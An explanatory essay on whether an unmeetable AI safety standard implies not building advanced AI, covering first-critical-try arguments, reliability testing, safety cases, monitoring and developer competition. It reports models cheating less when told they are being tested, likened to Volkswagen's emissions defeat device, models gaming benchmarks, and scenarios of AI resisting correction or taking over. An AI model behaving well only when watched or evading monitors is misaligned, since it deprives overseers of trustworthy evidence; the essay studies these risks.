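# Whether an unreachable AI safety standard argues for not building the system

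## The dispute over what follows if AI cannot be made safe enough

Some researchers hold that nobody should build very advanced artificial intelligence without first meeting an exceptionally high standard of safety, because a failure could be worldwide and irreversible. Critics commonly reply that this standard is unreasonable because no one can meet it. Supporters of the standard accept that no one can meet it, but conclude that no one should build such a system, or at least not yet.

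The dispute is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, uses the term the same way, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, is one such model. Developers train such a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers inside the program until the outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they only partly understand how the result works.

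Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it could do otherwise. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. Developers can switch off a weak system that pursues the wrong thing and try again, but they need to have aligned a system before it can resist or evade correction.

### Why there may be no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He argues that above some level of capability, an AI system could kill everyone if its goals called for it. Developers can study and fix mistakes made below that level, but a serious enough mistake above it would leave nobody to learn from it. So alignment has to work on what he calls the "first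 critical try". He thinks human science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, because people would find out which ideas worked.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) responds at length to the natural suggestion that developers practise on weaker systems. ASI means artificial superintelligence, a system far smarter than people. He argues that developers can only run experiments whose failure they would survive, and that those experiments differ from the dangerous case in at least that respect. A weak system that reasons correctly will see that it cannot win a fight with humanity, while a strong one may see that it can. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars, which tells you little about whether they would run off with a billion.

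His historical cases are the Mars Observer and the Maginot Line. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, test chambers that imitated space and near-perfect knowledge of the physics, but it still lost the spacecraft. France spent the 1930s building fortifications based on the lessons of the First World War. Its commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans came through faster, and France fell in 1940. France had only one chance at the war, although its soldiers had many chances to win or lose a skirmish.

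These cases show that capable people often fail at projects they cannot repeat, but they don't establish a failure rate, and some such projects succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. The moon landing worked the first time. Engineers manage this by rehearsing in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. For Carlsmith, the frightening part of the AI case is the separate claim that no rehearsal will be close enough, perhaps because the AI systems will be working to mislead the people who study them.

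Carlsmith also doubts that the critical moment has to come in its most extreme form, where a single system could take over the world by itself. He thinks people should work to prevent that by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. He is less hopeful about preventing a situation where many AI systems could take over together, since defending against one powerful AI may require relying on others.

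The remaining disagreement is about how much developers can learn from weaker models. Yudkowsky accepts that they will learn something but denies that it will be enough. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who replied beneath the 2026 essay, expects work on weaker systems to cut the chance of catastrophe substantially, and complains that Yudkowsky seldom engages with the most plausible reasons for expecting this. Neither offers a measurement that would settle the disagreement. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, an essay on the same side as Marks, compares alignment to bridge-building, where engineers with good enough blueprints don't put up the same bridge a hundred times to learn whether it is safe. The comparison is fair, but it leaves open whether anyone will have the blueprints in time, which the essay names as the biggest concern.

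### Good behaviour during tests

A related worry, which researchers can already study by experiment, is that a model able to tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. This matters because developers judge a model largely by its behaviour in tests. Some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the 2026 safety report.

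*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. Peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

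Anthropic's own figures give limited support to the same conclusion. Internal readouts from its model Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic did not report whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, an omission that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes.

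Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted its score considerably, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. Evidently the models try to infer the test's purpose and sometimes get it wrong. The results are reassuring about the six models but less so about testing, because a tester who does not know which way a result is skewed cannot correct for it.

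### The security mindset

If a system may face its hardest trial only once, and tests may mislead, the right question is how it could fail, not whether it usually works. In computer security, the security mindset is the habit of asking this question and assuming that a system will come under pressure at its weakest point. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) introduces the idea with an ant farm, which came with a card to post to the manufacturer, who would then mail out the ants. A friend of Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card.

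Schneier wrote that good engineering means thinking about how to make things work, while security means thinking about how someone could make them fail. Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure constantly. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, made a better distinction. Engineers mostly plan for unintelligent failure, such as lightning striking a power line, while security professionals plan for somebody who studies the system to break it.

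Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Coral describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, so it has roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. A random input has about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of causing trouble, so ordinary testing would find no fault, even at a billion random inputs a second until the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program might find a bad input in an afternoon.

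Her main example is the password file. The simplest way for a computer to check passwords is to store a list of them, which a careful programmer hides. A more careful one encrypts the list and hides the key elsewhere, or hides seven keys in seven places. Yudkowsky calls this "ordinary paranoia", in which the programmer imagines an attack and blocks it. But the machine can still recover every password, so an attacker who tricks it can too, and a flaw that exposes one hidden key probably exposes all seven.

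The deeper solution is to store no passwords at all. The computer keeps only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. At login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody will read the file, because a thief who reads it still has no password to type in. Amber objects that the system still isn't perfectly safe, since someone may choose "password" as a password. Coral agrees and adds that an attacker might read a password from the computer's working memory just after the user types it.

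Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight, while its operators slept, he replied that the design should not depend on that guess. It should measure improvement and, past a set amount, suspend the system until a programmer approves, so that the operators stay safe however fast it improves. This reasoning applies even without a human attacker, because any process that searches hard for ways to reach a goal, as a capable AI would, can find rare states that its designers never imagined.

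### Standards, assurance and three conclusions

A safety standard sets how safe a system must be, and how strong the evidence of its safety must be, before anyone may build or use it. Assurance is evidence strong enough to justify confidence that the system meets the standard. A system can be safe without assurance. For example, an old bridge may stand for another century even though nobody has the calculations to show that it will.

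The safety standard at issue in AI is lower than its critics sometimes suppose. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful and useful AGI with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He asks for justified belief that some people will survive, not for proof or perfection. Even so, he thinks developers are not on course to meet this standard with present techniques. People who would hold AI to the standards of other dangerous industries think developers are even further from meeting those.

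*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to the 2017 dialogue, contains all the main responses to the possibility that no one can now meet the standard. In it, Amber has invested in a company with a hundred million dollars to build flying drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Coral says security would require a founder with the security mindset and, on a very optimistic estimate, either two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less.

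Amber argues for lowering or dropping the standard, calling it an "unreasonably difficult requirement" and asking Coral to back down a little. Coral objects that relaxing a rule does not stop thieves from robbing the drones. Her objection applies only where the rule guards against a real danger, and Coral herself accepts lower standards elsewhere. If software destroys nothing important when it fails, she says, fixing bugs as they turn up is probably the better use of money. A reader's comment beneath the dialogue extends the point to banks, which tolerate steady fraud losses because they are small enough to absorb.

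Coral then asks whether the drones carry little enough cash that the company could repay every customer after a day of total failure, and whether paper receipts would expose an error within a day. Amber says no, and Coral concludes that the world would be better off if the company did not exist, which means it should not be built. A decision not to build can be permanent, but *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* observes that most people who want to stop AI research want to stop it until certain conditions are met.

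The remaining option is to build only as much as can meet the standard. Coral's model for this is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. It does less than a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers refuse to include more code than they can review with the same care. The equivalent in AI is a capability cap, which limits how capable a system may become, or limits a stand-in for capability such as computing power.

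Competition complicates both refusing to build the system and deliberately limiting its abilities. Amber fears that a careless rival will reach the market first, and Yudkowsky raised the same problem in 2022. He argued that if the leading developers all abstain, weaker ones will reach the dangerous level a few years later, unless progress in computer hardware and software stops worldwide. A deliberately weak AI would be safe but of little use for stopping a rival. His 2026 essay emphasises refusal. An aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that reverses ageing would decline, knowing that nobody understands enough to do it safely, and he thinks a wise engineer would decline to build superintelligence for the same reason. The two essays are consistent if everyone declines, which is why people who reach this conclusion tend to call for a halt that binds every developer.

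People can agree that AI cannot be made safe enough and still disagree, without any mistake in logic, about what to do. For example, a town might want a road bridge across a gorge, but its engineers cannot show that the bridge will hold because they know too little about the rock under one pier. Everyone on the council accepts this, but one councillor wants to build and open the bridge anyway, another wants to wait until someone has drilled into the rock, and a third wants a lighter bridge for pedestrians and bicycles, which the engineers can show will hold.

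Whether to open a bridge that cannot be made safe enough depends on more than the rock beneath it. Suppose people now cross by a ferry on which two passengers drown each year, and the engineers' best guess is that the bridge has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of collapsing and killing fifty. That averages half a death a year, so the councillor who would open the bridge has a good argument. The argument fails if the alternative is a safe road that takes ten minutes longer. A footbridge makes sense only if the town can keep lorries off it. In every case, the town would survive a collapse and could build again with better knowledge of the rock. If Yudkowsky is right that alignment must work on the first critical try, the developers of a misaligned superintelligence could not try again.

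## What it means for a safety standard to be out of reach

Someone who calls an AI safety standard unattainable may mean any of four things. A town that wants to build a safe bridge over a gorge could face a version of each. Its engineers might know too little about the rock under one pier to show that the bridge will hold. The gap might be too wide for any material to span. A strong enough steel might be possible, but nobody yet knows how to make it. Or the bridge might hold only if a quarry across the county border stops blasting, which the town has no power to order. These four meanings don't all support the same answer about whether to build.

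### Impossible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that people will never fully control advanced AI, whatever methods they invent. Part of his argument is about what control would mean. In his example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally brakes in the middle of the motorway. A slightly more sensible one pulls over at the first safe spot. Another infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next services, and a car with complete authority might decide that the passenger needs exercise and drive to a gym. The more the car relies on its own judgement, the less the passenger's order counts. Yampolskiy concludes that no point on this scale gives both complete safety and complete control.

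That seems right, but it rules out only a standard that requires both in full. Most passengers would be happy with a car that pulls over at the first safe spot. Yudkowsky's own safety standard requires far less than perfect control.

Yampolskiy also relies on mathematical limits to checking programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the procedure on itself and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted. Henry Gordon Rice later extended the result to practically any question about what a program does. So nobody can write a checker that correctly reports, for every AI program, whether it will ever do something harmful.

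But a developer only needs to verify one program, and gets to choose which. A program that prints "hello" and then ends clearly won't run forever. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system core they had written with the proof in mind, does what its specification requires. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Such a checker will reject some safe programs, and the programmer rewrites them until it accepts one. Undecidability applies equally to spreadsheets and lift controllers, so it doesn't by itself show that AI can never be safe.

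The remaining difficulty is practical. The seL4 team could write down exactly what their operating system kernel should do, but nobody has a comparable specification for an AI that acts in the open world. Developers also do not train today's models in a way that makes them easy to check. Proposals for provably safe AI try to fix both problems. Yampolskiy could answer that any system general enough to be worth building will be too general to check, and he may be right, but no theorem establishes that.

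If he is right, the argument implies that systems of that kind, at least, should never be built, because waiting cannot bring the standard within reach. People who want a temporary halt need the weaker claim that the standard is out of reach for now.

### Beyond present methods

Few people dispute the weaker claim that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, will always behave as intended. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, makes this claim in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute points to recent incidents, one of which happened during its own testing.

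Methods for measuring the risk are as immature as methods for controlling AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI will suddenly produce far more powerful ones.

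A safety standard that current methods can't meet, but later ones might, supports "not yet". Yudkowsky takes this position when he says that a hundred years and unlimited retries would be enough. "Not yet" can stay true indefinitely, because methods have to catch up with systems that keep changing. A developer who waits a year for better methods, while the models also advance by a year, may be no closer to the standard.

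### Safe, perhaps, but impossible to show

Software engineers had to deal with systems that might be safe but lacked the evidence to show it long before frontier AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In civil aviation, for instance, the usual target is fewer than one failure that could bring down an airliner per billion flying hours.

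The obvious way to show this is to run the software and wait. Suppose failures arrive at random at a steady rate of r per hour. The chance of getting through t hours without one is then e⁻ʳᵗ, where e is about 2.718. A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below r should keep going, without a failure, until a system that failed at rate r would have had only a 1 − C chance of lasting so long. Setting e⁻ʳᵗ equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives:

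t = −ln(1 − C) / r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the tester needs to test for about three times the average time between failures that the claim implies. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Years for one copy, 95% confidence |
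|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 |

The first and third rows mark the least and most demanding levels for continuously running functions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Its drafters highly recommend statistical testing at the most demanding level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that they also recognise such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

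Running many copies of the program at once would shorten the test. A thousand copies could finish in 340 years, and a million, which a large AI company could easily run, in about four months. But the hours count only if the copies meet the same situations, in the same proportions, as they will in use. If a program has a maintenance mode that technicians hardly ever switch on, any amount of ordinary running gives almost no evidence about how the program behaves in that mode. And if the program fails during the test and somebody repairs it, the result is a new program, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

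Another shortcut is to rely on what engineers believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give roughly even odds to another t hours without one. So if an engineer tests for a thousand hours and then claims a billion, nearly all of that confidence comes from what the engineer believed before the test.

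Engineers can also use what they know about how the system is built. They might have two teams write the same program separately, so that the aircraft is in trouble only if both versions fail at once. If each version fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Showing the one-in-10,000 figure takes 30,000 hours of testing per version, about three and a half years. But the two teams may well make mistakes on the same difficult part of the problem, and then the failures would not be independent. Checking directly that joint failures are as rare as the multiplication implies would take 300 million hours of testing, which the second version was meant to avoid.

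Measurement is still useful. According to Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest", but these are often enough. If a simple mechanical cut-off backs up the software, engineers may only need to show that the software fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies, which takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure.

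On paper, the safety standard that Yudkowsky proposes for AI is far easier to test than an airliner's. If each trial either succeeds or fails, a tester needs ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) trials without a failure to show with confidence C that the chance of failure is below p. At 95% confidence, that is 299 trials to show a chance below 1%, and only five to show a chance below 50%, the figure he names. But each of those five trials would be the launch of a superintelligence, and nobody can run them if alignment has to work on the first critical try. AI developers have too few trials that resemble the dangerous case, which is a different problem from the shortage of test hours in aviation.

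### Tests that the system can recognise

The formula also assumes that the system behaves in the test as it would in use. A bridge responds to the engineers' test lorries as it would to any others of the same weight, but software can detect a test and behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

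Suppose an AI model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining tenth of the testing hours can reveal a fault, so the tester needs 30 billion hours instead of 3 billion. In general, the tester must divide the original figure by the share of tests that the model mistakes for real use. The tester doesn't know this share, and if it is zero, no number of hours is enough.

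In the peralice experiment, a developer who ran only the version labelled as a benchmark would have seen about a fifth of Claude Fable 5.2's cheating. The six models that Hsu and Arnesen tested erred in the safer direction by doing worse in tests.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Developers who cannot test their way to a low number may try to argue their way there, with a calculation or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given use. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed the limit of this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which they applied to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. The true risk has two parts:

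P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. A reader thinks that about one such argument in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is one in ten. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in a thousand to the reader's estimate, which is a thousand times the risk given in the safety case. Refining the original calculation will not help, because the reader's estimate falls substantially only if the argument becomes less likely to be wrong, or if there is a separate reason to expect safety even when it is wrong.

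Very capable people do make such mistakes. The American physicists who designed the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954 wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

### Assurance in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is a long argument of this kind. One of its claims is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, a review of how the company trained the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combined, they can support the stronger claim, but only if they would not all fail together, which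 is the same difficulty as with the two teams of programmers. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects that someone is watching, that could undermine the alignment assessment. It could also undermine the good record of earlier models, if they did the same. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the alignment assessment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of the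 safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR's review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and METR states that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. Even so, the assurance that a model is safe because it cannot do much harm no longer applies once a later version can.

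METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review with much wider access, covered the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. It again accepts that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So reviewers who agree about the level of risk can still be unsure whether a model has crossed a developer's early-warning threshold.

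As models grow more capable, developers hope that monitoring will make up for what they cannot show about alignment. A monitor, often another AI model, reads an agent's actions and written reasoning as it works and steps in before any harm is done. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how this oversight was likely to erode unless people intervened. The institute then tracked the problem in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

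That finding describes a trend, and monitors may still catch most of what matters. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, so nobody knows how much monitoring can weaken before it becomes inadequate. But the trend is a problem for developers who planned to rely on monitoring once they could no longer argue that their systems were safe because their capabilities were limited.

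If nobody can produce the evidence a safety standard requires, the usual conclusion is that the system should not be built yet. More of the same tests would not meet the standard, so developers would have to wait for a new kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings. The conclusion becomes "never" only for someone who believes that such evidence is impossible, which is a claim like Yampolskiy's.

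### Out of reach for one developer

Some standards are within reach of an industry but not of any single company in it. Protecting a model from a hostile state's hackers, for example, may require a government's help. Whether a standard is out of reach also depends on what it covers. A company can always ensure that its own system causes no catastrophe by not building it, but that does not guarantee that nobody else's system will cause one.

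Suppose five developers are each going to build a system with a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the chances are independent. The total risk is about 9.6%. If one developer stops, the total falls to 7.8%, or stays the same if the others take over its customers and staff and build more. If the world's standard were a total risk below 5%, three of the five would have to stop, so no developer could meet the standard by acting alone.

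A safety standard may also be out of reach because a company lacks knowledge that its competitors have. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to tell competitors in private how they train and monitor models, so they learn about one another's methods mainly from published work, which is seldom detailed enough to copy. Cotra therefore wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that competitors and independent scientists can use it. She thinks companies should keep slowing down on their own when their safety practices require it, but that lasting safety will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and across borders.

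People draw different lessons from the conclusion that a developer should not stop alone. Supporters of a halt take it as a reason for rules that bind everyone, while a developer may take it as a reason to keep going until such rules exist. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandons its commitments to slow or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The developer's reading is weaker when the standard concerns its own system, since a rival's recklessness does not make that system any safer.

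## The argument from an unmet standard to not building

People who move from "nobody can meet the standard" to "nobody should build" usually leave some of the steps unspoken. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A failure of a sufficiently advanced AI system could be worldwide and irreversible, so nobody should build one without assurance that such a failure is very unlikely.
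2. Nobody can give that assurance now.
3. Building without the assurance is worse than not building.
4. Not building is possible.
5. So nobody should build such a system now.

If the demand for assurance is a binding rule, a lack of assurance is enough to conclude that the system should not be built. The claims that building is worse and that not building is possible explain why the rule should bind. Many standards are not binding. Airlines aim never to lose a suitcase, but they keep flying without meeting that standard because losing a few suitcases is better than grounding the planes. Someone who wants AI developers to stop has to hold that AI is different and that developers can stop.

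The critic starts from the other end:

1. Nobody can meet the standard, so if the standard is right, nobody should build advanced AI now.
2. We clearly should build it.
3. So the standard is wrong.

Both sides accept that if the standard is right, nobody should build now. The supporter adds that the standard is right and concludes that nobody should build now (modus ponens). The critic adds that somebody should build now and concludes that the standard is wrong (modus tollens). Both inferences are valid, so neither side can win by finding a logical error in the other's argument.

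Nobody can consistently believe that the standard is right, that it is out of reach and that building now is acceptable. If a developer is certain that the standard is out of reach, its confidence that the standard is right and its confidence that building now is acceptable can add up to at most 100%. If it is 80% sure that the standard is right, for example, it can be at most 20% sure that building now is acceptable.

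The supporter starts from the standard and concludes that we should not build, while the critic starts from the claim that we should build and concludes that the standard is wrong. Everyday cases show that either can be right. A town council that allowed no chance of drowning would have to close every swimming pool, and most people would keep the pools and drop the rule. But suppose a pilot finds ice on the wings and the airport has run out of de-icing fluid. A passenger who says that the flight clearly has to leave, so the rule about ice must be unreasonable, is arguing in the same way as the people who want to keep the pools, and the pilot should ignore him.

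The two cases differ in where the confidence comes from. People know roughly how many swimmers drown, and they value pools anyway, whereas the passenger wants to get home and hasn't thought about the ice. So when a critic of AI safety standards says that we clearly should build, it matters whether the critic has already counted the danger. If the claim rests on the benefits alone, it cannot refute a standard meant to guard against the danger. If the critic has weighed both, the disagreement is about whether building without assurance is worse than not building. A supporter of the standard faces the same test, since anyone who sets a standard by looking only at the danger has left out the benefits of building.

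### "Ought implies can"

Critics often add that developers cannot have a duty to give assurance if they are unable to give it. This objection relies on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, which philosophers shorten to "ought implies can" and usually trace to Immanuel Kant.

That is true of a duty to give assurance, but the rule is to build only with assurance, and a developer can always comply by not building. A driver who has just drunk a bottle of wine cannot be sober within the hour, but can still obey the rule against drunk driving by taking a taxi. People don't generally treat the difficulty of sobering up quickly as an objection to that rule.

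The reply works only if abstaining is possible, as it is for someone who can take a taxi. A pilot who discovers ice on the wings at 10,000 metres can no longer choose not to fly, and has to look for the least dangerous way down. Some people think AI development is in the same position because rivals will not stop. But a company can still obey the rule by not building, even if this achieves little. "Ought implies can" is a stronger objection to a duty of humanity as a whole, because the world can refrain from building only if enough governments and companies act together.

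In *AI Regulation*, his opening statement to a United States Senate hearing in July 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that systems be removed from the market if they break certain rules, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists make biological weapons. He anticipated that developers might say they cannot prevent this because language models have no notion of truth, and replied, "This is no excuse." In a separate statement for the Senate, Russell said developers should have "to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release.

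Russell's rule is about release, so a company could comply by building a system and keeping it in the laboratory. Keeping it there is enough if the danger comes from what customers do with it, but not if the system could do serious damage from inside the company.

Russell also writes of ensuring "with absolute certainty" that such systems stay safe, a far stricter standard than Yudkowsky's and one that critics can reject far more easily. He sets the standard so high partly because the safety has to last so long. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he describes his research problem as how people can keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves. A 1% chance of losing control each year compounds to about a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

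### Three objections

A system that has not been proven safe may still be safe, and how strongly the missing proof suggests danger depends on how easily a safe system could have supplied it. Suppose ten of 100 systems are dangerous, and an assurance process passes half of the safe ones and none of the dangerous ones. It passes 45 and fails 55. Ten of those 55 are dangerous, so failing raises the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 18%. If the process is too weak to pass any system, failing it leaves the chance at 10%.

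Frontier AI seems closer to the second case, since nobody yet knows how even a safe system could earn a pass. To that extent, the critic is right that the lack of proof is not a sign of danger, but the argument for not building doesn't need it to be one. If a 10% chance of catastrophe is too high to accept, it is too high whether or not the system has failed a test. The supporter does need some reason to think the chance was not tiny to begin with. A new flavour of ice cream doesn't need a safety case because its chance of causing a catastrophe is tiny.

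Some rules that no one can meet are badly written. A demand for proof that an AI system will never harm anyone would rule out every product ever sold, so a critic can fairly reject it. But Yudkowsky's fifty-fifty threshold is so lax that most ordinary products would pass it easily.

When a standard goes unmet, either the standard is too strict or the thing being judged is unsafe. If a fire inspector requires doors that survive temperatures no house fire reaches, she should change the rule. But if she requires doors that survive an ordinary fire, and no manufacturer can supply them, the building is unsafe whether or not she approves it. Even when an AI safety standard is too strict, it should be replaced with a reasonable one, which a particular system might still fail to meet.

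The objection that not building also has victims is the hardest of the three to answer because it is true. If advanced AI would have brought a cancer cure forward by five years, the people who die of cancer in those five years are victims of the decision to wait. Weighing their lives against a possible catastrophe is partly a matter of calculation, but a medical case shows why the same gap in the evidence can justify opposite decisions.

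Suppose researchers have tested a drug only on animals, and doctors guess that it has a 20% chance of curing whoever takes it and a 10% chance of killing them. A woman with a few weeks to live asks for it. Her doctor could reasonably agree, because she will certainly die without the drug and has a one in five chance with it. Now suppose the same drug is offered to a million healthy people to protect them from an illness that would kill 100 of them. On the doctors' estimate, the drug would kill about 100,000. The evidence about the drug falls equally short of the usual standard in both cases, which differ only in how much harm comes from going without it.

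Advanced AI is more like a drug that might cure the dying woman but might also start a contagious disease, so her consent is no longer enough to justify using it. A critic could answer that the whole world is in the dying woman's position, perhaps because a pandemic or a nuclear war will probably destroy it unless AI helps. That would be a strong argument for building, but the critic would have to show that the world is in such a bad state and that waiting would not help. Even a dying patient should hesitate to take a drug if she can expect to live for a year and the trial results are due next month.

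### The missile shield that nobody could trust

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Critics called the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, "Star Wars". Its planners imagined satellites and ground-based rockets shooting down Soviet missiles in flight, with a network of computers controlling the battle.

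In May 1985 the programme's managers invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel of advisers on the software. The panel's nine members were each paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas had advised the United States Navy for more than a decade, had spent over eight years on software for military aircraft, and did not oppose military work. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter.

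In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas took his standard from the president's goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete. This required extremely high confidence that the software would work in an attack, and he thought nobody could ever have that confidence. The programmers would have to write software to tell warheads from decoys, even though the enemy controlled what both looked like and could change them on the day of the attack. They could not know which computers and communication links would survive. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it was used in a war.

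Nobody could repair the software during a nuclear attack either. Parnas argued that software becomes reliable because people use it, find the faults and fix them. He recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, but a nuclear attack would be over too quickly for such repairs.

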